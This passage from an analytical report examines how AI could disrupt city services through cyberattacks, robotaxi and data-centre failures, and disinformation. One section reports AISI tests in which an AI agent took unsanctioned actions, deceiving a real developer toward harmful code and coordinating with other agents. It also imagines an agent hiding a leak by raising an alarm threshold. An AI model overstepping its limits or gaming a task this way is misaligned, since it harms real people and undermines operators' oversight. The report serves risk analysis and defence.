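A state might also want to do damage without provoking a war. The attackers in Murray and colleagues' grid scenarios aim to cause billions of dollars of damage while staying below the threshold for unequivocal retaliation. The attackers in Lloyd's scenario limit their plan to avoid "all out war", which is hard to believe when the plan includes blacking out New York and Washington. The suspected Iranian attacks of 2026 fit the pattern better. They hit water systems, a small power plant and refrigerators, and few people lost a service for long.

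An attacker can misjudge that level. Knake warns that a grid attack could easily do more harm than intended, and that even exploring fragile control systems might break something. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that more attacks could make an accidental catastrophe more likely. AI could therefore raise the risk even if every government wanted to avoid a disaster.

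Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt a state that expects to stay anonymous. Knake thought in 2017 that the American government would be confident about the culprit within weeks, but AI could not yet write most of an attacker's tools. The dispute over who attacked the French refrigerators shows that doubt can persist after a smaller incident. Governments would investigate a week-long blackout far more thoroughly, and it would probably happen during a crisis with an obvious suspect.

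#### States at war

Fear of retaliation restrains a state much less once fighting has started. On 3 January 2026, Caracas lost power while American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Zonouz attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems, not to bombs or cut power lines. He does not say how many people lost power or for how long, and he does not mention AI.

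Military planners may have little use for a week-long blackout, since a raid needs only a few hours of darkness. If they do want one, they often have more reliable weapons than cyberattacks. Russia's missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply than its hackers. A cyberattack would be more attractive against a distant country that is hard to bomb. The risk of a week-long regional blackout therefore depends heavily on the risk of war between major powers, and better hacking tools do not directly determine the risk of war.

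#### Criminals

Criminals mostly want money, and a regional blackout is a poor way to get it because it would draw the full attention of several governments and cut power to the banks and companies that might pay. Knake does foresee criminal groups becoming rich enough to hold a grid to ransom, but they are more likely to cause wide disruption through ordinary extortion. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts how Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. Language models were not yet much use to hackers then. If AI leads to many more such attacks, some will probably hit a hospital or utility whose failure affects a whole city.

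#### Small groups that want harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists and other small groups may be less afraid of retaliation than states are. A lack of capacity has held them back. Knake doubted in 2017 that any terrorist organisation had both the intent and the means to attack the American grid successfully. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI will change this by letting individuals cause disruption that only governments could cause before.

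A small group still looks unlikely to black out 100 million people, since it would lack the test equipment and would have to hide a hundred intrusions. It could more plausibly black out a single town or city with exposed controllers and few staff. Such a group would not need to wait for a war, would not care much about staying below the threshold for retaliation, and could try elsewhere if the first attempt failed.

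## Disruption by AI systems with no attacker behind them

The harm a city's own AI can do by failing depends largely on whether it only advises people or controls equipment itself.

Electricity companies mostly use AI for advice. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for planning and managing equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions. The table shows typical arrangements in several city services, though practice varies.

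| Use | Usual kind of AI | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand | Machine learning from past demand and weather | Staff use it to decide which power stations to run |
| Timing traffic signals | Machine learning or simpler optimisation | It often changes the lights directly, within fixed limits |
| Emergency dispatch | Speech recognition and some language models | Dispatchers decide whom to send |
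| Air traffic planning | Predictive models | Planners decide whether to change schedules |
| Driverless taxis | Neural networks trained on driving | It controls the car directly |

Even when a system acts directly, a simple device may guard against its errors. Traffic signal cabinets commonly contain a monitor that detects conflicting green lights and switches the signals to flashing red. A bad timing plan is therefore more likely to cause a traffic jam than a crash.

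Most of these systems are not language models. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) distinguish machine learning, which finds patterns in data such as meter readings, from its newer branch, generative AI, which produces new output such as text. A demand forecast is a number, so a program can easily reject one far outside the normal range, but a paragraph of advice is harder to check automatically. Utilities are nevertheless starting to use generative AI in the field. Dairyland Power Cooperative, an American electricity company, has built a private system, VoltWrite, which inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses and which the company offers to other rural cooperatives.

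Small utilities often buy products with AI built in, and Stewart and colleagues point out that these utilities rarely have the bargaining power to get a supplier to change the products.

### Four kinds of failure

People may follow an AI system's wrong output without checking it. Suppose a city will need 2,000 megawatts at 6 p.m., and the system's forecast is 5% too low. The grid operator prepares 1,900 megawatts and a reserve of 150, so nobody loses power. If the forecast is 10% too low, the operator has only 1,950 megawatts, including the reserve, and may have to cut off some customers. Staff could catch an error that large by comparing the forecast with yesterday's demand, but they may have stopped checking if the forecasts have been good for years. CSIS adds that these systems' recommendations are hard to verify because nobody can easily inspect how they were produced.

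Many machines can also fail in the same way because they run the same software. Suppose each of 800 driverless taxis has a 1% chance of stalling on a given night. If the taxis fail independently, about eight stall and traffic is hardly affected. If they all share one fault, there is a 1% chance that all 800 stall together. The average is eight in both cases, but only the shared fault can block a city's roads. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled nearly 3,800 cars because a software fault could lead them onto flooded roads, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*.

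Losing a shared model or cloud service can stop many machines at once, even if each one works. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), which could mean either the loss of a central service or a fault in every car's software. The outage stranded passengers for hours, and videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). Power companies are also relying more on shared services as they move some of their operational tools to the cloud. If a company needs a cloud service to restore power, and the service's data centre needs that power, each may have to wait for the other.

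Finally, staff can slowly lose the skill to work by hand, and nobody may notice until the AI fails. Stewart and colleagues warn that the grid is becoming too complex for people to follow unaided, and that relying on AI could condition them not to understand it. Since fewer than a quarter of the surveyed grid operators use AI in daily operations, staff have probably lost little of this skill so far. Losing it would matter a great deal in an emergency like the one in Minnesota, where crews kept the water flowing by running pumps themselves.

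### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car waits for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

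According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote workers rose well above normal. The workers fell behind, and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

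Queues often break down suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. Cars rarely wait long if 35 requests arrive each minute, but if 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Stalled cars can also hold up others. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so someone might have to free particular cars first. He thinks this may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

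At least three taxis directly hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for such situations.

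Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, but only 829 of its cars drove there between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled taxis, which is the number of stops rather than cars. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve about 60 cars. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

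Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the blackout and the dead traffic lights. It has an interest in saying so, but congestion would have been severe anyway with the lights out across much of the city. The AI made an existing citywide disruption in San Francisco worse, most seriously for the people trying to end it.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact a remote worker at dark lights, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check in an emergency, so an error in the shared software could affect more cars before anyone caught it.

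Other weaknesses are harder to assess. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to have a person answering emergency crews within 30 seconds. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the phone networks, and then extra remote workers would not help.

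A company can avoid stranding its cars by taking them off the road early. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it paused its Bay Area service before a storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Earlier that month, California had temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one when three cars entered an active construction zone. Pausing the taxis would itself be disruptive if most residents depended on them, but few do so far. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives a total of about 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American cities, an average of fewer than 5,000 a day in each.

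### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI also affects the power supply because its data centres use so much electricity. When the grid is disturbed, equipment in the data centres switches them to batteries or generators. This protects the computers but can cause problems for the grid if many data centres switch at once.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's protection worked properly, isolating the fault and then repeatedly trying to reconnect the line. This caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid.

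NERC traced most of the loss to a simple counting rule in the data centres' controls, which involved no AI. If the controls counted a set number of voltage dips within a set time, typically three in a minute, they switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then dropped off the grid for hours.

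A sudden loss of demand raises a grid's frequency and voltage. In this case the voltage peaked 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment that was raising it. NERC did not think the grid had been in danger. Power Magazine points out that none of this would appear as a problem in a data centre's own records, which helps explain why the industry was slow to deal with it.

Not all of the 1,500 megawatts was used for AI. Data centres also store files, run websites and process payments, and NERC did not break down the lost demand by use. Cryptocurrency mines have dropped off the grid in similar ways, and NERC (2026) has reviewed those cases separately. But AI is a major reason data centres are growing so fast, and AI training may particularly strain the grid because thousands of chips can start and pause calculations together. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*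 (2026) reports that large computing sites have caused significant oscillations within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, after another line failed. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, lost about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand, almost 4% of the power its customers were using. PJM brought supply and demand back into balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

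The data centres disconnected in two waves. The first raised the voltage, and the high voltage made a second group disconnect, which would have raised it further. The Iberian blackout of 2025 grew through a similar loop, but with generators disconnecting instead of data centres. If enough data centres disconnected at once, the voltage might rise so far that generators disconnected too, and homes could then lose power. PJM was far from that point in July, but it lost two and a half times as much demand as in the 2024 event.

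American authorities have so far required more reporting than change. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It lists seven actions for grid companies, such as studying what would happen if many data centres disconnected at once, testing new sites before they open and installing equipment to record how the sites behave. NERC's later update describes these as actions that companies must implement, but according to the alert itself they are not mandatory and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August.

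On 16 July 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for large computing sites by 31 December. PJM does not expect these to include "ride-through" rules, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Those rules should follow in 2027. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT presented proposed ride-through rules in February, according to NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). At the time, it had about 5,700 megawatts of large sites in operation and another 17,000 at various stages of approval.

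### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can go wrong in many more ways than driverless taxis and data centres, which follow fairly narrow rules. In July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own security tests.

AISI found similar behaviour when it had seven models attack simulated company networks between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

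In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for targets and tried to deceive one of them into accepting harmful code. The developer refused. The model wrote in its reasoning that the website was probably real, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. In another run, an agent left instructions for other agents on how to coordinate. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

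About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. A utility should not expect that rate from its own agents, because AISI had asked the models to attack something and had switched off their developers' safety filters, and one model accounted for nearly all the incidents. The disclosures show that agents can act on real systems when nobody intended them to. The models were still working towards the goal of the test, so the disclosures are not evidence that any model was aiming to disrupt a city.

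At a utility, the more likely danger is that an agent carries out an ordinary task in a harmful way. Suppose a water company tells an agent to stop an alarm that keeps going off. The agent could find and fix the faulty sensor, or it could raise the level at which the alarm sounds. Both would stop the noise, but raising the level could hide a real leak.

Even rare errors of this kind would recur at scale. If an agent exceeded its instructions in one task out of 100,000, a utility that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would see three or four cases a year. Most would probably be trivial. But if many utilities used the same model, an unusual situation that led to a harmful action at one might do so at the others.

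A single mistaken command is unlikely to cut off most of a city's water for a day unless it affects something that many stations share. An agent that treated the repair crew as an obstacle to its task would be much more dangerous. The July incidents make this a little easier to imagine, because Mythos 5 changed its approach after another user flagged its code as malicious. Still, AISI could end the tests by shutting down its own machines, and a utility could stop an agent the same way if it had not spread beyond the utility's machines.

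### Would an AI protect the grid it runs on?

AI's need for electricity is a reasonable argument against one scenario, in which an AI with a lasting goal plans far ahead and considers causing a long blackout across a whole region. In such a blackout, data centres would eventually run out of diesel, and the factories that make chips and spare parts would stop.

The argument is much weaker for a single city. The Virginia data centres ran on their own backup power for hours in 2024, although the grid around them was still working. Copies of a model can also run in several countries, so a blackout in Madrid would not stop the ones in Ireland. And an AI could disrupt a city's traffic or phone service without cutting the power to any data centre.

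It also assumes that the AI takes its own future into account. The agents in AISI's tests were trying to finish a short task, which a power failure the following week would not have affected. An AI can also destroy something it needs by accident, as Claude did when it disabled the controller it was working on in Forescout's trial. If a person is directing the AI, what matters is whether that person needs the grid.

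### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Since nobody can rely on an AI to protect the grid, official advice focuses on limiting what its failures can affect. In their 2025 guidance, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies and seven partners set out four principles: companies should understand how AI can fail, use it near machinery only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, make named people responsible for testing it, and keep humans able to overrule it.

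The agencies' advice includes sending data out of the control network for an AI to analyse, so that the AI has no access to the network itself. A company can ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let customers turn it off. The agencies also want staff to keep the skills to run the plant without AI.

Stewart and colleagues recommend matching safeguards to the possible harm. An AI that can disconnect power lines may need a manual fallback, while one that writes energy reports for customers can run with less supervision. They also note that AI is not widely regulated in the American electricity sector, and they do not expect rules to keep up with its adoption.

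Keeping a person in charge is sensible, but staff can get more requests than they can handle. Waymo had people checking its cars' decisions, and the service broke down because too many cars needed checks at once. A control room could have the same problem. Two operators on a night shift can review one AI suggestion every ten minutes, but not 200 in the minute after a storm brings down several lines. They would have to approve some unread or leave them unanswered. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require driverless-taxi companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. The guidance for utilities is voluntary, so a company can introduce AI without testing whether its operators could keep up in an emergency.

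## False information that changes how residents and operators act

A company that keeps AI away from its machinery can still have its service disrupted if its staff or customers believe something false. A railway may stop its trains as a precaution after a false report that a bridge has fallen, or many drivers may queue for petrol at once because they wrongly believe it is running out. Each response would be sensible if the report were true, but the response itself causes the disruption.

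### The bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show that part of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster had collapsed. The bridge carries the West Coast Main Line, one of Britain's busiest railways. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of the picture at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m., according to LBC. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, mostly in the local area but with effects as far away as Scotland.

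Few passengers noticed. Most trains at that hour carry freight or sleeping passengers, and sleeper trains run slowly enough to make up lost time, the railway expert Tony Miles explained in a BBC passage reposted by the forum user defrost. He was more concerned that sending out an inspection team could affect its other work for days. Even if all 32 trains had lost the full 90 minutes, the total delay would have been 2,880 minutes. A driver's report of a track problem in January 2026 led to more than 10,000 minutes of delay, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată*.

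Stopping the trains was the right decision, even if the picture was probably false, because a 90-minute delay does far less harm than a train running onto a broken bridge. The minister Lord Hendy said in a parliamentary answer (Department for Transport, *Railways*, 2025) that Network Rail treats such a picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. It slows or stops trains and sends staff to look, while asking drivers and checking cameras and sensors on the structure.

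AI was probably used to make the hoax picture, though this is unproven. A BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which flagged possible alterations (GDN Online), but this is weak evidence because chatbots don't detect fakes reliably. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS noted in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that nobody had verified where the picture came from. Someone could also have made it with ordinary photo-editing software. AI's main advantage would have been speed, because such a picture is most believable in the first hours after an earthquake, before anyone has checked the bridge.

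Many similar fakes have little effect. People shared an AI-generated picture of a collapsing bridge in Wyoming, Michigan, more than a thousand times, but police said it didn't cause a surge in emergency calls (FOX 17's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns*). In India, false pictures showed flooded stations on the railway around Bhagalpur, but trains ran normally. The railway was investigating whether the pictures were made with AI (Jagran's *AI से स्टेशन पर भर दिया पानी!*). It was already patrolling the tracks day and night because of the monsoon, so it probably had less need to rely on a stranger's picture.

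Software that recognises AI-made pictures can help, but it doesn't establish whether the event happened, which is what an operator needs to know. In Full Fact's *No evidence viral picture of ‘migrant lorry’ stopping on M62 is real* (2026), fact-checkers found an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools in a picture of an incident on an English motorway. The same watermark can appear on a real photograph that someone has only brightened with those tools. The road operator had no record of the incident, which was more informative than the watermark.

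### False discounts and London's power lines

Residents could overload a power grid if enough of them used more electricity at the same hour. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines whether an attacker could cause this in Greater London. The attacker sends people a message offering a false 50% discount on electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. Those who believe it wait until then to charge their cars or run their washing machines, which adds to demand when it is already high.

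To estimate how many people would respond, Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 residents of five American cities, paying each of them $0.50. Most questions asked how likely residents were to change their electricity use or forward the message, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 10 ("definitely"). Some asked how many friends would have to send them the message before they acted on it. Because people may exaggerate, Raman and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities in three ways, with a score of 5 becoming 50%, 25% or 12.5%. The survey therefore does not give a single share of people willing to act.

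They then simulated networks of a million people. The attacker sent the message to 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and each recipient could forward it to up to three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding because earlier research on a billion cases of online sharing found that most go no further. Between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population acted on the message, depending on the assumptions. More people acted when the message contained no web link, so the usual advice not to click on links would not help much.

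The detailed layout of London's power lines is not public, so Raman and colleagues reconstructed it from a road map, assuming that the lines follow the streets. They counted each building as one household and connected it to one of nine large substations by a single route. In their main simulations, a line switches off if

(peak demand during the attack − normal peak demand) ÷ normal peak demand > 10%

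and everything beyond it on the same branch then loses power. If 15% of residents have an electric car and the attacker messages 30% of the population, the share of residents who lose power ranges from 5.6% to 100%.

The results depend heavily on the 10% limit. In one case, where 17% of people act on the message and 20% have electric cars, 35.4% of consumers lose power. That falls to 5.9% if the lines can carry 15% more than the normal peak, and to 1.4% if they can carry 20% more. Raman and colleagues also found that a London grid not upgraded between 2020 and 2025 could fail completely if 5% of people acted. If the power companies had already upgraded it for the number of electric cars expected in 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everyone acted.

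Real networks often have a second way to supply a street, and cables can usually carry a modest overload for a few hours. The model also leaves out the power company's response. Raman and colleagues argue that extra generation would not help, because the problem is in the lines. They do not model how long the blackout would last. But a line that switches off to protect itself should be undamaged, so engineers could probably restore power that night as demand fell, well within a day.

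#### What people do with real offers

The survey probably overstates how many people would act. Participants had already read the message, and saying they would respond took no effort. A real recipient has to notice the message, believe it, remember it at 8 p.m. and have something useful to switch on.

Even when an offer is genuine, a message that gets more people to agree to it may not change what they do. *Impact of Timing and Type of Requests for Flexible Domestic Energy Use* (Simpson, Schein and Metcalfe, 2023) studied about 650,000 British households that could earn money by using less electricity for an hour. A text message reminder made people about 23% more likely to sign up for the event, but the study found no compelling evidence that it changed how much electricity they used.

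No later study seems to have tested false discount messages, but energy companies have sent real ones. *A Demand-Side Alternative to Renewable Curtailment* (Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120,000 customers in Britain and Spain in the summer of 2025. Emails sent a day ahead offered customers a 50% discount, free electricity or another reward for using power at a particular time. The 50% discount raised consumption by 14% in Britain and 7% in Spain, while free electricity raised it by 31% in Britain and 13% in Spain.

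If an attacker reached 30% of London's households and they responded like the British customers, demand would rise by about 4% (0.3 × 14%), less than half of the 10% that Raman and colleagues assumed the lines could bear. Forwarded messages would add to this, and a street with many electric cars might still overload its own line. If the message reached every household, the 14% rise would exceed the limit. But households use more electricity on a winter evening than in most summer hours, so the same extra consumption would be a smaller percentage increase.

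A British winter trial with about 55,000 participants gave a similar result. Centre for Net Zero's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) found that customers increased their consumption by 11.1% on average when they were paid to use more. They responded slightly less at short notice, when an attacker would have the best chance of avoiding a public warning. Some customers were reluctant to use more even when the request was genuine, because they were used to being told to save energy (NESO).

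In an earlier trial, by contrast, ordinary households raised their evening use by 131% when asked, and owners of electric cars by 617%, according to Power Technology. A whole city may not respond as strongly. *Threat from being Social* (2020) notes that electricity pricing schemes had done well in small trials with volunteers but had consistently failed to scale up. Still, the figure for car owners suggests that the attack would become more dangerous if many more people bought electric cars and the grid did not keep up.

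Criminals already send false messages in the names of energy suppliers. BalticWind.EU describes campaigns in Poland that did this to steal customers' data and money. No known attacker has used such messages to cause a blackout.

#### What AI would add

Useful language models barely existed when Raman and colleagues did their study, and the attack does not need one, because anybody can write a two-sentence discount offer. It would be harder to get the offer onto the phones of 30% of London's population, nearly three million people, before the phone companies or the police noticed.

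AI could help more with a rumour that needs many apparent witnesses. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary computers can produce political messages in the voices of consistent invented people, without a human writing or checking the messages. In an exercise described in *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), participants with some programming experience found it surprisingly easy to learn the tools for running AI accounts on social media. Both works concern opinion and propaganda. Neither tested persuading people to leave home or drive across town, which is a different task.

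Drivers may be easier to influence than electricity customers, because changing route takes little effort. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* surveyed drivers about false reports of accidents and congestion, then simulated how their detours would clog nearby streets. Many said they would change their driving, and in the simulation an attacker could concentrate the jams in a business district. But this study also relies on what people say they would do, and drivers can see when a road is clear.

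### Panic buying and false alarms

Britain's petrol shortage of September 2021 shows why the truth does not always end a panic. News spread that BP would close some petrol stations because it lacked tanker drivers. Ministers said, correctly, that the country had plenty of fuel, but motorists rushed to fill up and many stations ran dry within days. Parts of south-east England had shortages for about two weeks. Even people who knew the country had enough fuel had good reason to queue, because others were emptying the pumps. The original news was true and AI was not involved, but a convincing false report could start the same process.

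Authorities have sent false emergency alerts by mistake. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for one small area to almost ten million people. A correction followed within about 20 minutes, but mistaken alerts kept arriving into the next day, and officials had to ask residents not to turn off phone alerts. In Hawaii in January 2018, a state employee sent a false missile warning, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Nobody has linked either mistake to AI, and there is no well-documented case of an AI-made notice emptying part of a city.

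An attacker would struggle to reproduce those mistakes because the warnings came through the government's own alert system. A forged notice on social media has less authority, and residents can compare it with the official one.

### Flooded emergency lines

False emergency calls can keep help from people who need it. In October 2016, a teenager in Arizona shared a web link that made iPhones dial the emergency number repeatedly, and police in the city of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. This did not involve AI. More recently, a Californian teenager admitted making more than 375 hoax calls, many of them meant to send armed police to a school or someone's home (swatting). Some reportedly used a computer-generated voice, but older speech software can also produce one, so he may not have used modern AI.

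AI could make each false emergency call take longer to handle. A call-taker can dismiss a silent call in perhaps ten seconds. If an artificial voice could answer questions for three minutes, each call would take 18 times as long, and an attacker would need far fewer of them. Public reports do not describe anyone disabling a city's emergency line this way.

*Over reliant and underprepared* (2026) used a hypothetical scenario in its interviews about emergency response, in which false calls about shootings draw police away from the real target of a physical attack. A flood of calls then overwhelms the city's emergency centre and spills over to the centres that back it up. The false calls cause only a short disruption, but it comes when a delay of several minutes could lead to deaths.

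### Why these disruptions are usually short

Spreading false information is a much cheaper and quicker way to disrupt a service than breaking into its systems, and the attacker needs no knowledge of its equipment. The person behind the Lancaster picture needed very little money or skill to stop trains on a main line, while the intruder at the Monterrey water utility had far more elaborate tools and never affected the water.

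But the attacker has much less control over how long the disruption lasts. Network Rail could reopen the line as soon as someone had looked at the bridge, because there was nothing to repair. After an attack on equipment, crews may have to replace a controller or search a network for the intruder. An attacker can post another picture, but operators will probably be more suspicious of it, especially if they can check with a camera.

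Suspicion of reports is also a risk. A railway that receives 50 false reports of damage in a week can inspect each one and keep delaying trains, or start ignoring reports and eventually miss a real one. AI makes it easy to produce a different fake picture for each report. Andrew Koeller, a spokesman for the police in Wyoming, Michigan, told FOX 17 that officers have to respond to the information they get and check it.

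Some checks also take much longer than looking at a bridge. A water company would need a reason to take a contamination threat seriously, such as signs of a break-in at a reservoir. It may then tell residents not to drink the water until laboratory tests come back, and standard tests for bacteria take about a day. A single false threat could therefore deprive most of a city of drinking water for a day.

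False information is likely to do the most harm during a real infrastructure failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that unreliable emergency communication can obstruct the response to damaged infrastructure, and that this matters more than the amount of false content in circulation. In a long power cut, many residents lose phone service and cannot receive corrections, while the crews who would check a report are busy elsewhere. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, news outlets repeated a statement, attributed to Portugal's grid operator REN, blaming the outage on a rare atmospheric effect. REN said it had never issued the statement. That rumour gave people no reason to do anything dangerous, but a false report that the water was poisoned, or that power would be off for a week, could have sent them driving to the shops while traffic lights were out.

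## Whether defenders can keep pace, and what specialists expect

A water company can use the same AI models as the people attacking it. Software makers can use models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. In August 2026, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to Antena 3. Models can also check settings, such as who may log in to which machine, and rehearse attacks, as Claude did on an American laboratory's mock waterworks.

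Once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm that it is real, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. For a city's water supply, the answer may depend more on how fast utilities can fix flaws than on how good the models are.

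### AISI's trial on its own systems

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes spending two weeks using models to look for weaknesses in a separate copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy had the same defences but no real users or data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

Models attacked the platform, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. The most useful finding was that an ordinary user could combine five steps to get into other users' work. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and the whole trial cost less than £1,000.

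AISI also had a model read the platform's source code and report problems. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit in practice. It also used the most staff time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate those flaws from the important ones.

The trial also tested alert systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

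A small town could afford £1,000 but would have more trouble finding an experienced engineer to sort through the warnings. AISI could also work on a copy of its platform without interrupting anyone, whereas few small water companies have a copy of their waterworks.

### Why utilities benefit late

Industrial controllers often stay in service for twenty years or more, and manufacturers may stop issuing updates long before owners replace them. Installing an update usually means stopping the equipment, so a plant that runs day and night may have to wait months for planned maintenance. If a model finds a flaw in January and the plant next shuts down in October, attackers have nine months to use it. They can also study the published fix to locate the flaw, and models now do this well, at least for ordinary software.

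A company that can't patch a device can still protect it, for example with a firewall that lets only one computer contact it. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, wants AI companies to help build AI defences around systems that nobody can patch, according to Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026). Such defences would need careful limits, because wrongly blocking an operator's command could stop a pump.

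Many utilities have not done basic security work either. WaterWorld's *Whitehouse warns of growing cyber threats to U.S. water systems* (2026) cites a government survey in which fewer than a quarter of American water and wastewater utilities assessed their cyber risks every year. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told the Financial Times that companies often protect industrial equipment poorly because it used to be so hard to attack.

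The US government started several programmes in 2026 to help defenders. S&P Global (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to make it easier for local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks to get AI security tools. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) adds that these tools may include the most advanced models "where appropriate". On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to identify the most urgent flaws and tell companies how to fix them. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a briefing by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, notes that the clearinghouse is not open to the public and that it is unclear how it will work.

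The American Public Power Association, which represents locally owned electricity companies, uses money from the Department of Energy to assess the security of its members' office and industrial computer systems. Its vice president Michael Coe told S&P Global that the industry and the government would have to fix flaws as quickly as AI found them.

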